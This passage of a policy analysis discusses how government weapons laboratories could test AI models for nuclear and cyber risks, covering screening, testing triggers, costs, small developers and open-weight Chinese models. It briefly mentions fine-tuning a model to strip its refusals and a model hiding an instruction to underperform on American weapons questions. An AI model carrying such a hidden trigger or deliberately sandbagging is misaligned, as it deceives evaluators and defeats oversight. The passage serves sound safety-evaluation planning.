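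Screening with unclassified problems lets uncleared staff do the first round of testing, but it can miss dangerous cases. Suppose 10 of the 108 combinations of model and risk were dangerous, and the screen caught nine. The laboratory would save half its work but never fully test the tenth. It could find out how often this happens by fully testing a few randomly chosen models that pass the screen. Testing five a year would take less than a third of one team's time.

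A laboratory that runs full tests only after a jump in ability should compare each release with the last version it tested fully. Suppose a developer puts out six releases in a year, each scoring four points higher than the one before, and a rise of five points triggers a full test. The second, fourth and sixth releases would qualify. If the laboratory instead compared each release with the previous one, none would qualify, even though the score rises 24 points over the year. The laboratory would also need a separate rule for new tools and larger teams of agents, which can make a product more capable without any change to the model.

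Outside research centers would help most with cyber tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using centers such as the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing as reviewers. These centers already have secure buildings, but a center that ran 36 tests a year would still need about three full teams. For nuclear tests, the centers could supply elicitation specialists and statisticians, but few of their staff could judge a weapon design.

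The most efficient combination is shared hosting, automated questions for every release, and full tests after a jump. With 54 full tests of two weeks each and a day of automated questions for all 108 cases, four teams would be busy about two thirds of the time and cost the government roughly $18 million to $38 million a year. If all six developers released models together, four teams would still miss some deadlines. Six teams could just finish within 30 days with careful scheduling, while the original plan would need 18. This combination relies heavily on the secret questions, so part of the saving should go to replacing them before models can answer nearly all of them.

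### Small developers

Testing is harder for small companies. Testing six releases for three risks each would require 18 tests and take more than two engineers' time for a year. That is a tiny share of OpenAI's staff but about 6 percent of a company with 40 employees. The smaller company would also have to wait for clearances and might have no office experienced in government contracts.

The ATOMIC Act's nuclear evaluation program would apply only to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. This threshold would keep the number of tests manageable and exempt companies whose models are probably less capable. But spending is an imperfect guide to danger. A small team might spend a few million dollars fine-tuning a powerful downloadable model on physics papers and produce a model more useful to a weapons program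 than a much larger company's general chatbot.

Unclassified screening would suit small developers because it needs no engineers with security clearances. A model that scored far below models the laboratories had already found harmless would need no further testing. If a model scored unusually high, the developer could give the laboratory the weights and a manual, and the laboratory's own elicitation specialists could do the remaining testing. Small developers could also share a cleared liaison, perhaps through an industry group, if the liaison kept each developer's methods secret from the others.

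Access to testing could become a commercial advantage. A bank choosing between two chatbots might prefer one that a weapons laboratory has tested, even if the other is just as safe. The government should therefore either offer testing to any developer that asks for it or not let the large developers advertise their tests.

### Downloadable models

The laboratories can test downloadable models, including Chinese ones, without the maker's consent. They can also fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, as an attacker could. The copy on the classified computer is identical to the public one, although users may later improve their own copies.

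DOE's budget request covers open-source as well as proprietary AI, and NIST wants part of CAISI's increase to pay for analyzing leading Chinese models. If six makers of downloadable models each released four versions a year, testing them for the same three risks would add 72 tests to the 108 in the example. At three weeks per test, the total of 180 would require 12 teams.

Security staff would treat a Chinese model more cautiously than an American one. The weights are only numbers, but the files that come with them can contain programs, so technicians should load the weights with their own software. An isolated network prevents the model from sending data out, but the model could still contain a hidden instruction to perform badly when it recognizes an American weapons question.

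A bad result for an open-weight model is much harder to act on than one for a closed model, because nobody can recall the weights. A public warning would advertise the model to weapons programs, and a private warning to a Chinese developer would give a rival nuclear power a hint about what American scientists consider important. US officials could ask American hosting sites to remove the model, which would deter casual users but not a government or a determined group.

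The results would still be useful to people who guard against nuclear smuggling and secret weapons programs. If a downloadable model can now explain a production step that used to require a rare specialist, inspectors can no longer be reassured by a lack of specialists. They might watch more closely for purchases of the materials and equipment for that step, which a model cannot supply.

The same tests would also help officials decide how much to ask of closed developers. If a free, downloadable model answers a question as well as Claude does, blocking the question in Claude offers little extra protection. If only an unreleased closed model can answer it, a filter would protect the public until downloadable models catch up. If that took six months, the government would have learned of the danger six months in advance through the classified test, though it could not prevent it.

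The government can ask American developers of downloadable (open-weight) models to let it test their models before publication. That test is the last chance to keep a dangerous ability from spreading, so when several releases arrive together, laboratories should test these models first. The White House's voluntary framework, however, excludes open-weight models.
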